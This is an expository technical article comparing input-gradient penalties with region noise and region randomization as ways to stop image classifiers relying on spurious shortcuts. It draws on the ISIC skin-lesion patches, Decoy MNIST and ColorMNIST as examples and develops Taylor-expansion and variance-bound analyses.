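# When penalizing input gradients on a spurious region differs from adding noise to it or randomizing it

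## Region noise, region randomization and the gradient penalty

An image classifier can learn to rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. If a person can mark the shortcut in each image, there are two kinds of correction. One corrupts or replaces the marked part during training so that it no longer reliably predicts the label. The other leaves the images unchanged and adds a term to the training loss that grows with the model's sensitivity to the marked part, measured by a derivative. Neural network researchers showed in the 1990s that the two corrections have nearly the same effect when the corruptions are small and random. Their effects can differ for large corruptions and for models whose slope varies from one input to another.

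The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive of skin lesion photographs is a well-studied case. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, point out that about half of its benign images show a brightly coloured, band-aid-like patch and that none of the malignant images do. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) counts patches in 9,209 of the 19,370 benign images (48%) in one version of the data. According to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), the patches come from a study of moles in children, in which researchers placed them next to healthy lesions.

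A network cannot determine this, and the patch is easier to learn than the lesion. In the experiments of *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks*, the uncorrected model did well on test data with patches. On test data without them, it classified half of the benign lesions as malignant, no better than chance. It could also classify a melanoma photographed beside a patch as benign, which is a more worrying error.

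### Terms

The *region* is the part of the input (pixels or features) that a person has marked as irrelevant to the label, here the patch. The *mask* $m$ is defined separately for each example and equals 1 on the region and 0 elsewhere, so it is zero everywhere when an image has no patch. The *core features* are the inputs outside the region that should decide the label, here the lesion. Rieger and colleagues generated the masks automatically by splitting each image into segments with a standard algorithm and keeping the segments whose average colour was far from typical light skin.

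Let $f(x)$ be an output of the model on input $x$. The *input gradient* $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast the output changes with each entry of $x$. Its entries on the region form the region gradient, $g = m \odot \nabla f(x)$, where $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication.

*Region noise* means training on $x + m \odot \varepsilon$ in place of $x$, with the label unchanged, where $\varepsilon$ is zero-mean random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn afresh each time. Published methods vary slightly. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds $\alpha$ times the average loss over several noisy copies. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) adds Gaussian noise to everything outside a core mask. In its experiments, deep networks overfit to this noise and lost accuracy on clean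 images, and withholding the noise from randomly chosen batches (half of them, for example) gave a better trade-off.

*Region randomization* replaces the region's content entirely with a random draw that does not depend on the label. The label itself again stays the same. For the skin images, that could mean pasting patches onto benign and malignant photographs at the same rate. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) describes a related method for interactive learning, in which a user lists the components that the model wrongly treats as relevant, and a procedure turns the list into counterexamples and adds them to the training set.

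All of these treatments aim to reduce *dependence on the region*, which is the change in the model's output when only the region's content is replaced. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* describes such a test on ISIC, using ten melanoma images that both a biased and an unbiased network classified correctly and blending five chosen patch images onto each. Dependence compares the model's output at two inputs that may be far apart, whereas the region gradient describes how the output changes near one input. Most of the differences between randomizing the region and penalizing its gradient follow from this.

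### The penalty of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez

The gradient-based correction in its standard form comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. With $n$ indexing examples, $d$ inputs and $k$ classes, and with $\hat y_{nk}$ for the predicted probability of class $k$, they minimize

$$
L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^{2} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .
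$$

The left-hand term is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the right-hand term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The middle term is the *region gradient penalty*. For each training example it takes the derivative of the summed log-probabilities with respect to every input, discards the inputs outside the region, and adds up the squares. (Log-probabilities worked best in practice for Ross and colleagues; other choices of output behave differently once a model becomes very confident.)

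Ross and colleagues penalize input gradients instead of perturbing the input because methods that simulate perturbations "require defining domain-specific perturbation logic" and theirs does not. This objection is fair, since randomizing a patch requires choosing a replacement, such as a grey fill, synthetic skin, or a patch from another photograph. Each choice can leave its own traces, and the right one for skin images is useless for hospital records. The gradient penalty needs only a mask of the region. Ross and colleagues also prefer a soft penalty to deleting the region outright, because human masks may be imprecise and deletion would remove good pixels along with the bad.

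Choosing $\lambda$ is hard because models that use the shortcut score better on a validation set that also contains it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the penalty and the cross-entropy have roughly equal magnitudes, which in most of their experiments meant $\lambda = 1000$. When $\lambda$ is far larger, the cross-entropy has almost no effect on training and the model does no better than guessing.

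Their clearest test used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a 4×4 grey swatch in a random corner of each image. The shade of the swatch encodes the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% on the test set, while the same network reached 96% on digits without swatches. Penalizing gradients on the swatch pixels brought test accuracy back to that baseline. Because the shade is random in the test set, this is evidence that the penalty reduced the network's dependence on the swatch, and not only its gradients there.

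The penalty did worse on the skin images. Rieger and colleagues compared it with their own method and found that it lowered the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) from 0.87 to 0.75 on test images without patches. That comparison deserves some caution, because memory limits forced them to use small batches, a low learning rate and a narrow search over settings. Penalizing a gradient requires taking the gradient of a gradient, which they say more than doubles the memory a network needs. Region noise does not require this second gradient or the extra memory.

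### The first-order link

The near-equivalence of noise and penalty takes only a few lines to derive. Take a single output $f$ and the squared loss $(f - y)^2$, and let $H$ be the region Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the inputs in the region. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

$$
f(x + m\odot\varepsilon) \;\approx\; f(x) + g^{\top}\varepsilon + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{\top}H\varepsilon .
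$$

Now subtract $y$, square, and average over the noise. The cross term $2(f-y)\,g^{\top}\varepsilon$ disappears because the noise has zero mean. The square of $g^{\top}\varepsilon$ averages to $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, because the components of the noise are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. For the same reason $\varepsilon^{\top}H\varepsilon$ averages to $\sigma^2$ times the trace of $H$, the sum of its diagonal entries. What remains is of order $\sigma^3$ or higher:

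$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+m\odot\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] \;\approx\; (f-y)^2 \;+\; \sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2 \;+\; \sigma^2\,(f-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H .
$$

Dropping the last term leaves the squared loss plus a region gradient penalty with $\lambda = \sigma^2$, a relation called the *first-order link*.

The argument belongs to Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, who put the noise on the whole input; confining it to a region changes only which derivatives appear. Bishop also gave a reason for dropping the last term. A flexible enough network that minimizes the noisy loss outputs the average label for each input, up to a correction of order $\sigma^2$. The residual $f - y$ then averages to nearly zero over the labels that go with that input, even if individual residuals are large, and the trace term contributes nothing at order $\sigma^2$. (His printed formula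 has an extra factor of ½ on the second derivatives. Direct expansion does not produce it, and neither does the version in Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*.)

An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, derived the objectives that networks minimize under noise on inputs, outputs and weights. An was more guarded, describing the penalty terms from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" those of ordinary regularization. That description is fair because the formula contains a trace.

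*Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation* (Rothfuss, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) gives the expansion for a general loss, in which small noise adds $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace of the loss's Hessian. For squared loss, that trace splits into the gradient and curvature terms above. For cross-entropy, Bishop also derived a squared-gradient term, divided by $f(1-f)$.

The value of $\lambda$ that matches a given noise level depends on how training uses the noise. If training combines a clean loss with $\alpha$ times a noisy one, as in the objective of Heo and colleagues, the clean loss has total weight $1+\alpha$ and the gradient term has weight $\alpha$, so the matching value falls to $\lambda = \sigma^2\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. Adding noise to only half the batches has the same effect as $\alpha = 1$ and halves the matching value. A comparison of the two treatments that ignores this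 factor uses a penalty that is stronger than the noise treatment.

Ross (2018) observes in his thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, that the gradient penalty with a mask of all ones, applied only to the log-probabilities of the predicted classes, essentially recovers "double backpropagation", which Drucker and Le Cun introduced in 1992 to improve generalization. Bishop's result connects noise to this kind of penalty, applied to every input at once. Restricting the penalty with a mask turns it from a general smoothing method into a correction for one particular shortcut.

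The derivation leans on five assumptions:

- The noise has zero mean. Otherwise the cross term survives and pushes the model in a particular direction.
- Its components are independent and share one variance. If neighbouring pixels move together, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the penalty becomes $g^{\top}\Sigma g$, which charges some directions more than others.
- The standard deviation $\sigma$ is small compared with the distance over which the model's slope changes.
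- The model is smooth, with second derivatives everywhere the noise reaches.
- The Hessian term vanishes or averages out, as it does in Bishop's argument for a flexible network at its optimum with plenty of data.

The next section covers replacing the whole region, which breaks the assumptions of zero mean, independence and small $\sigma$. The section on curvature adds back the Hessian term, and the section on ReLU units drops the smoothness assumption.

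The Taylor series alone doesn't show how small the noise must be for the approximation to hold. *Noise Injection* instead treats averaging a function over Gaussian noise as heat diffusion, which has the same effect, and uses the mathematics of diffusion to indicate where the Taylor approximation is relevant. Noise blurs the loss over a distance of about $\sigma$, and a gradient penalty can replace this blurring only while the model is nearly linear over that distance.

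### A toy with two inputs

An example with two features illustrates most of what follows. Let $c$ be a core feature and let $s$, equal to $-1$ or $+1$, be a region feature. The label $y$ is also $-1$ or $+1$, and in training $y$ always equals $s$. This correlation is stronger than in ISIC, where half the benign images have no patch. The core feature is $c = y + u$, where the error $u$ is independent of the label and has mean zero and variance 0.25. Outside the training data, $s$ is independent of $y$, but $c$ is still related to $y$ in the same way.

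Take a linear model, $f = ac + bs$, with squared loss, and add noise $\varepsilon$ to $s$. The output moves by exactly $b\varepsilon$, so

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(ac + b(s+\varepsilon) - y)^2\big] = (ac + bs - y)^2 + \sigma^2 b^2 .
$$

This is an equality because the slope with respect to $s$ is $b$ everywhere and the Hessian is zero, so the expansion has no remainder. Region noise and the region gradient penalty therefore give the same training objective, with $\lambda = \sigma^2$, for every $\sigma$ and any shape of noise distribution.

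Minimizing over the training distribution gives $b = 1/(1+5\lambda)$ and $a = 4\lambda/(1+5\lambda)$:

| $\sigma$ | $\lambda = \sigma^2$ | weight on region, $b$ | weight on core, $a$ | change in output when $s$ flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.04 |

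Without treatment, the model puts no weight on the core feature, since $s$ predicts the label perfectly and $c$ does not. Mild noise barely helps. The noise must be about as large as the gap between the two values of $s$ before the model relies much less on the region, and some weight remains on the region at any finite $\sigma$. The last column shows the model's dependence on the region, which always equals $2b$, twice the slope. A linear model therefore cannot have zero gradient on the region at its training points and still use the region. This guarantee comes from linearity and does not extend to networks.

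In the linear case, noise and the gradient penalty can both become less effective as the region grows. Suppose the region consists of $D$ pixels that all carry the same signal $s$, each with its own independent noise. The model can spread a total weight $B$ evenly over them, which reduces the penalty on that total to $\sigma^2B^2/D$ because the noise averages out across pixels. At $\sigma = 1$ the total weight on the region is $D/(D+5)$, which is 0.17 for a single pixel, as in the table, and 0.76 for sixteen, the size of a Decoy MNIST swatch. Heo and colleagues prove a closely related result for noise training and count it as a drawback of robustness methods when the region is large. In a linear model, the gradient penalty with the matching $\lambda$ has the same minimum, so switching from noise to the penalty doesn't help unless $\lambda$ also rises with the size of the region.

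## From small noise to replacing the whole region

A network's slope with respect to the region varies from input to input, unlike a linear model's. The change in the network's output when the region is replaced therefore depends on the slopes at every point between the old content and the new.

### The path between two contents

Write $r$ for the region's present content, $r'$ for a replacement, and $c$ for the core features, which stay fixed. Move in a straight line from $r$ to $r'$ and add up the region gradient $g$ along the way:

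$$
f(c,r') - f(c,r) \;=\; \int_0^1 g\big(c,\; r + t(r'-r)\big)^{\top}(r'-r)\,dt .
$$

The left side is the model's dependence on the region for this pair of contents. The region gradient penalty measures $g$ only at $t=0$.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the same integral to explain predictions. Its method, integrated gradients, integrates the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input to the actual input and attributes part of the change in output to each feature. The attributions sum to the whole change, a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives this property from the fundamental theorem of line integrals.

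The theorem doesn't automatically apply to networks, since ReLU and max-pooling units are not differentiable everywhere. A function can be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere and still violate it. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives the example of Cantor's staircase, which climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. The same paper states a version of the theorem that applies to deep networks, so if a network's output differs between two contents, its slope must be nonzero somewhere on the path, though possibly far from any training image.

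Suppose the region feature $s$ is again $-1$ or $+1$, and let $f = (s+1)^2/2$. The slope is $s+1$, which is 0 at $s=-1$ and 2 at $s=+1$. Flipping $s$ changes the output by 2, as much as in the untreated linear model. Someone who measured the gradient only at $s=-1$ would conclude that the model ignores the region.

The skin images come close to this situation. An image without a patch has a mask of zeros, so it contributes nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore measures gradients only on images with a patch, and never measures the slope at the other end of the path, where the patch is gone.

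To bound the output change from one end, we also need a limit on how fast the slope can vary. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, then

$$
|f(c,r')-f(c,r)| \;\le\; \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert r'-r\rVert + \tfrac12 M\lVert r'-r\rVert^2 .
$$

In the example, $M=1$ and the distance is 2, so the second term accounts for the whole change at $s=-1$. That term is negligible for small noise, but it may be most of the total when a patch is replaced, and the gradient penalty does not control $M$.

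### Replacement is not large noise

It is tempting to think of region randomization as region noise with a very large $\sigma$. The difference is that noise moves the content equally often in opposite directions, while replacement moves it towards whatever is typical of the replacements. Let $R$ be the random replacement, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The displacement $R - r$ has mean $\mu - r$, which is zero only if the present content happens to be average. A Taylor expansion of the squared loss therefore begins

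$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(f(c,R)-y)^2\big] \;\approx\; (f-y)^2 + 2(f-y)\,g^{\top}(\mu-r) + \dots
$$

where $f$ and $g$ on the right are values at the present content. Under region noise the second term averages to zero. Here it survives, and it is of first order in the displacement, whereas the squared-gradient term is of second order.

The effect of this term is easiest to see in a linear model, $f = a^{\top}c + w^{\top}r$, where the expansion has no remainder. The surviving term combines with the others to complete a square:

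$$
\mathbb{E}_R\big[(f(c,R)-y)^2\big] \;=\; (a^{\top}c + w^{\top}\mu - y)^2 + w^{\top}\Sigma w .
$$

The present content $r$ no longer appears on the right, so weight on the region can improve the fit only by shifting the output by a constant, and it adds $w^{\top}\Sigma w$ to the loss. If the model has an intercept for that constant, or if $\mu=0$, the best $w$ is zero in every direction in which the replacements vary. Region noise leaves $r$ in the loss, so some weight stays on the shortcut at any finite $\sigma$.

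In the two-feature toy, replacing $s$ with a fair coin flip between $-1$ and $+1$ gives a region weight of exactly 0 and a core weight of 0.8. The mean squared displacement is 2. Zero-mean noise with that variance, or a gradient penalty with $\lambda=2$, leaves a region weight of 0.09. Replacement therefore differs from noise and the penalty even in a linear model, where noise and the penalty match exactly. The whole difference comes from the displacement's nonzero mean.

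Two common variations weaken the result. The first replaces the region in only half of the training images. The shortcut still predicts the label in the other half, and the region weight in the toy example is 0.125 instead of 0. The second fills the region with one constant, such as grey, so $\Sigma = 0$ and the penalty $w^{\top}\Sigma w$ disappears. The model can't learn the shortcut from the filled images, but nothing pushes its region weights towards zero, so weights left over from initialization or pretraining can respond to a real patch at test time.

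A second way to use replacements is to ask only that the output stay the same, without reference to the label. Suppose $R$ comes from the region's own distribution in the data, for instance by copying the region from another image chosen at random. Then $R$ and $r$ are independent with the same covariance $\Sigma$, and averaging over the data gives

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(f(c,R)-f(c,r))^2\big] \;=\; 2\,w^{\top}\Sigma w .
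$$

This is a gradient penalty weighted by the region's covariance. A related result concerns permutation importance, the rise in a model's error after shuffling one feature across the data set. According to *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025), permutation importance in linear regression depends only on the size of the feature's coefficient and the feature's variance.

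When this squared change is added to the ordinary loss on clean images, the shortcut can again reduce the loss, so the treatment behaves like any other gradient penalty and leaves some weight on the region. Replacing the region and requiring the same label therefore differs from replacing it and requiring the same output, even with identical random draws.

Weighting the penalty by the covariance fixes the plain penalty's weakness on large regions, where a model can spread a total weight $B$ thinly over pixels that all carry the same signal. Replacement changes all these pixels together, so every entry of $\Sigma$ is 1 and $w^{\top}\Sigma w = B^2$ however the model spreads the weight. With $\lambda = 1$, the total region weight in the toy example stays at its single-pixel value of 0.17 for any number of pixels. The weighted penalty also ignores directions in which real content never varies,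 such as the difference between two pixels that are always equal. This is harmless as long as test images don't vary in those directions either.

### Gaussian noise of any size

For nonlinear models there is an exact account of zero-mean noise that doesn't need $\sigma$ to be small. Let $f_\sigma(x)$ be the model's average output over the noise at $x$. Splitting the squared error into a mean and a spread gives

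$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+m\odot\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] \;=\; (f_\sigma(x)-y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,f(x+m\odot\varepsilon).
$$

Noise training thus fits the averaged model to the labels and also penalizes the variance of the model's output under the noise. The curvature term in the small-noise formula comes from the squared error of the averaged model, because averaging shifts the output wherever the model is curved.

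If the noise is Gaussian, the variance has an exact expansion. For a single region feature $s$ it reads

$$
\mathrm{Var}\,f(s+\varepsilon) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\sigma^{2k}}{k!}\,\Big(f_\sigma^{(k)}(s)\Big)^2 ,
$$

where $f_\sigma^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th derivative of the averaged model. Deslandes and Houdré (2024), in *Variance Bounds*, obtain the formula for a standard normal variable by approximating it with a sum of many coin flips, and rescaling the variable brings in the powers of $\sigma$. The function must be infinitely differentiable, and its derivatives must not grow too fast with $k$. For a region with many pixels, the $k$-th term sums the squares of all the $k$-th partial derivatives. Every term is nonnegative, so any selection of terms gives a lower bound on the variance, which *Disorder chaos and multiple valleys in spin glasses* (2009) describes as a great advantage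 of the formula.

The first-order link keeps only the $k=1$ term of this sum and replaces the slope of the averaged model, $f_\sigma'(s)$, with the slope of the model itself, $f'(s)$. These changes have little effect if the slope barely changes within a distance of $\sigma$. Otherwise the two slopes can differ greatly, because $f_\sigma'(s)$ is an average of slopes over the noise, and positive and negative slopes cancel.

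The same averaged slope appears in research on explanation methods. SmoothGrad explains a prediction by averaging the model's gradient over noisy copies of the input. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs on perturbed copies and uses its coefficients as the explanation. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and a linear version of LIME for continuous features give the same answer on average if they use the same Gaussian noise. Both averages equal $\Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$, where $a$ is the noisy input and $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ is the noise covariance. The proof for SmoothGrad uses Stein's lemma, which expresses the average derivative under Gaussian noise in terms of the covariance between input and output.

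With independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the $k=1$ term is the part of the output variance that the best linear fit to the noisy outputs explains, and the later terms are the part that no linear fit can explain. The theorem equates perturbations with gradients over a finite distance, but it does not support using the gradient penalty in place of noise. Its gradients are averages over the noisy inputs, and the gradient at the unperturbed input does not appear in it. Agarwal and colleagues motivate SmoothGrad by noting that a model's derivative may fluctuate sharply at small scales, which makes the gradient at a single point less meaningful than an average over its neighbourhood.

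There is also an upper bound that uses only first derivatives. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality states that

$$
\mathrm{Var}\,f(x+m\odot\varepsilon) \;\le\; \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x+m\odot\varepsilon)\rVert^2 .
$$

In one dimension the inequality is a result of Chernoff from 1981, and according to *Gauss and the identity function* (2020) the two sides are equal only for a linear function. The constant doesn't grow with the number of noisy inputs, as *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) emphasizes, so the bound is as good for a thousand pixels as for one. *Stein-type covariance identities* (2018) adds a lower bound for one variable, which places the variance between two quantities built from slopes:

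$$
\sigma^2\big(\mathbb{E}\,f'(s+\varepsilon)\big)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}\,f(s+\varepsilon) \;\le\; \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f'(s+\varepsilon)^2\big].
$$

The variance can be large even when the gradient at the training point is small. Keeping the mean squared gradient over the noisy points small limits the variance, and some of the training methods discussed later penalize this mean squared gradient.

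Similar inequalities hold for some other distributions, and engineers use them to screen the inputs of computationally heavy simulations. They want to estimate the total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that one input explains, alone or together with others. For independent inputs, the index equals half the mean squared change in the output when a fresh draw replaces that input, divided by the output's total variance, so it measures dependence on the region in almost the sense used here. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) describes how the mean squared derivative gives an upper bound on the index, with a constant that depends on the input's distribution. Computing this bound takes much less computation than estimating the index itself.

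This guarantee is weaker than it appears when the region is randomized. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) notes that heavy-tailed distributions satisfy no ordinary Poincaré inequality and that derivative-based bounds may be too large to be useful. A distribution split into separate clusters has no finite Poincaré constant either, because a function can be constant on each cluster and still differ between them. Images with a patch and images without one may well form two separate clusters.

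### A sine wave on the region

The first-order link can badly overstate the effect of noise, as it does for $f = \sin(10s)$ at $s=0$, where the slope is 10. The link predicts that noise adds $100\sigma^2$ to the squared loss. The average output stays at zero by symmetry, so the true addition is the variance of the output, $(1-e^{-200\sigma^2})/2$. The table also gives the lower and upper bounds from the two-sided inequality.

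| $\sigma$ | first-order link | lower bound | exact | upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 100 | about 0 | 0.50 | 50 |

At $\sigma = 0.01$ the noise covers a small, nearly straight piece of the wave, and all the figures agree to within about 1%. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the link's prediction is too large by a factor of more than two. At $\sigma = 1$ the noise spans several full waves, and the prediction is too large by a factor of 200. Since the output stays between $-1$ and $1$, its variance levels off at one half while the prediction keeps growing.

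Both bounds are loose at $\sigma=1$, for different reasons. The lower bound is practically zero because positive and negative slopes cancel in the average, so almost all of the variance comes from terms with $k>1$. Squared slopes can't cancel, and the upper bound is 50. Averaging the squared gradient over the noisy points removes only half of the overstatement in this example. The upper bound still holds, but a penalty based on it would penalize this model a hundred times more than noise does.

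A smaller and faster wave, $f = 0.01\sin(100s)$, shows the difference between slope and effect even more clearly. Its slope at zero is 1, the same as that of the linear function $f=s$, so a gradient penalty at that point is the same for both. With noise of $\sigma=1$, the linear function has an output variance of 1, while the wave has a variance of 0.00005. Replacing $s$ with any other value changes the wave's output by at most 0.02.

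If a network's region gradient consists largely of ripples like this, the penalty spends its effort on smoothing them. That can make the penalty fall sharply during training while the model's dependence on the region hardly changes. It also makes $\lambda$ hard to compare across models, since the same $\lambda$ is severe for a rippled function and mild for a smooth one. (The link can err in the opposite direction too, where a small slope hides a large change.)

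### SITAR and noise of ordinary size

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, justify their noise treatment with a theorem that assumes small noise, but train with noise that isn't small. Their method, SITAR, works on the latent variables of a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into this short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The parameter β controls how strongly training pushes the latent variables towards a standard normal distribution. Higher values of β tend to separate features such as colour and shape into different latent variables.

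SITAR identifies likely shortcuts without a person marking a region. It computes the absolute correlation $v_i$ between each latent variable $z_i$ and the label, and treats a high value as a sign of a shortcut. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\alpha v_i$ to each variable. The classifier's loss has two parts. Cross-entropy on the noisy code penalizes wrong labels after the perturbation, and a consistency term, $\lambda_{\text{cons}}$ times the squared difference between the classifier's raw outputs (logits) on the clean and noisy codes, penalizes changes in the output.

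The theorem states that "for sufficiently small $\alpha$" this objective equals the clean cross-entropy plus a penalty on the gradients of the logits,

$$
\alpha^2\sum_i v_i^2\Big[\tfrac12 J_i^{\top}H_\ell J_i + \lambda_{\text{cons}}\lVert J_i\rVert^2\Big],
$$

plus higher-order terms. Here $J_i$ lists the derivatives of the logits with respect to $z_i$, and $H_\ell$ is the second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits. (One version of the proof drops a curvature term of order $\alpha^2$ by treating the average output change as zero, and the appendix of the current version includes that term.)

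The clearest experiments use ColorMNIST. Each digit is red or green, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of the training images but only 10% of the out-of-distribution test images. A classifier that follows colour scores about 10% on that test, and one that follows shape perfectly scores about 75%. With $\beta=2$, one latent variable controlled colour and had a correlation of about 0.72. Pal and colleagues then raised $\alpha$, and test accuracy rose from about 10% to between 65% and 70%, where it levelled off. They used $\alpha=1$ in their other ColorMNIST experiments.

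The latent variables have a standard normal prior, so their typical spread is about 1. At $\alpha=1$ the noise on the colour variable has a standard deviation of 0.72, which is most of that spread. The theorem's remainder consists of higher powers of $\alpha$, which are no smaller than $\alpha^2$ at $\alpha=1$. The theorem does not guarantee that the logits are nearly linear in colour over that distance, but if they are, it could still be accurate there, just as the link is exact for a linear model at any $\sigma$.

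Some of the results do follow from the small-noise formula. Equal noise on all latent variables left accuracy near 10%, as expected from a penalty that reduces sensitivity to shape as well as colour. At low β the colour signal was spread over many variables, the correlations had no clear peak, and accuracy again fell to about 10%. The formula also implies that very weak noise should hardly help, because at $\alpha=0.1$ the factor $\alpha^2v_i^2$ is only about 0.005 for the colour variable. This matches the failure at very small $\alpha$, but fits poorly with a remark in the appendix that the penalty is active for any $\alpha>0$ and that this explains gains even at small values.

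We can infer little about the mechanism from the levelling off, because the 75% ceiling limits any treatment that removes the influence of colour, whether it works through gradients at the training points or through output changes over a distance.

The most informative experiment varied $\lambda_{\text{cons}}$ with $\alpha$ fixed at 1. At $\lambda_{\text{cons}}=0$, noise was still added, but the method did no better than ordinary training. Accuracy improved modestly at 0.01 and 0.1, and came close to the ceiling at values from 1 to 10. The theorem partly explains this. With two classes, the cross-entropy contributes at most $\tfrac14\lVert J_i\rVert^2$ inside the bracket, and less as the classifier becomes confident, so at $\lambda_{\text{cons}}=1$ the consistency term is at least four times as strong.

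A rough calculation that doesn't assume small noise explains the failure at $\lambda_{\text{cons}}=0$ more directly. Suppose the two colours sit near $-1$ and $+1$ on their latent variable, as a balanced two-valued feature with unit variance would. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.72 then rarely makes red look green. Under this noise, the best classifier still gives a clearly red digit odds of about 7.6 to 1 in favour of the label that goes with red, down from 9 to 1 without noise. Shape gives odds of only 3 to 1, so the classifier follows colour whenever the two disagree, and test accuracy stays near 10%. On these assumptions, $\alpha$ would have to reach about 1.6 before the classifier followed shape instead.

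So at $\alpha=1$ most of the effect probably comes from the consistency term, not from the noise destroying the colour signal. At this noise level, the term penalizes output changes over about a third of the distance between the two colours, which is a stronger constraint than a small gradient at the training points. Measuring how much the extra distance matters would require training the same classifier with the explicit gradient penalty, at the weights the theorem prescribes, and comparing the two.

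The amount of corruption at a given $\alpha$ may also change during training, because the encoder trains together with the classifier and receives its gradients. The encoder can in principle move the two colours further apart relative to the noise, though this would increase its own loss. The theorem takes the code $z$ as given, so it doesn't account for this.

Pal and colleagues also tested SITAR on photographs, using training sets in which the shortcut predicted the label perfectly. When the task was to recognize blond hair in portraits, with gender as the shortcut, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and shortcut rose from 28% under ordinary training to 59%. When the task was to tell water birds from land birds, with the background as the shortcut, the same measure rose only from 24% to 31%, still worse than guessing. On tissue slides from hospitals not seen in training,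 average accuracy rose from 81.6% to 83.3%, a gain smaller than the 2.1-point standard deviation across SITAR's runs.

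## Curvature and higher-order terms

The first-order link drops the term $\sigma^2 e\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$, where $e = f-y$ is the model's error at the training point. This term is of the same order in $\sigma$ as the squared-gradient term that the link keeps. The region gradient penalty doesn't include it.

### The error-weighted Hessian term

The product $e\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$ can have either sign. It is negative when the output is too low and curves upward, or too high and curves downward. In both cases, adding noise to the region moves the output towards the label on average and so lowers the expected loss. Training with noise then favours more curvature, whereas a squared-gradient penalty can only add to the loss.

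Rifai and colleagues warned that if predictions overshoot or undershoot on average, adding noise may encourage a very large Hessian trace. They expected this to be less of a problem in ordinary supervised learning than in networks that reconstruct a whole image, because a supervised model with few outputs can drive its errors close to zero.

A single region feature is enough to see the effect. Suppose that the label is 0 and that near the training point $s=0$ the output is $f(s) = e + a s^2/2$. The slope at $s=0$ is zero for every $a$, so the gradient penalty is zero too and has no influence on the curvature $a$. Under Gaussian noise, $\varepsilon^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$ and $\varepsilon^4$ to $3\sigma^4$, which gives

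$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(e + \tfrac12 a\varepsilon^2)^2\big] = e^2 + e\,a\,\sigma^2 + \tfrac34 a^2\sigma^4 .
$$

This is lowest at $a = -2e/(3\sigma^2)$, where the loss is two thirds of $e^2$. With $e=0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the best curvature is $-20$, and the loss falls from 0.09 to 0.06. If the parabola continued as far as $s=1$, the output there would differ from the output at $s=0$ by 10. Noise that was meant to reduce dependence on the region would have created a large dependence just beyond its own reach. Weaker noise makes the best curvature sharper, because $\sigma^2$ is in the denominator. (A real network may be unable to bend this sharply, and its other training points also constrain it.)

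Bishop ignored the term on the grounds that errors average to nearly zero over the labels that go with an input. This no longer holds when the correction succeeds in stopping the model from using a shortcut. In the two-feature toy example, the best model that ignores the region is $f = 0.8c$. Since $y$ always equals $s$ in training, its average error is $-0.2$ when $s=+1$ and $+0.2$ when $s=-1$. The errors would average out for each input only if the model used the shortcut.

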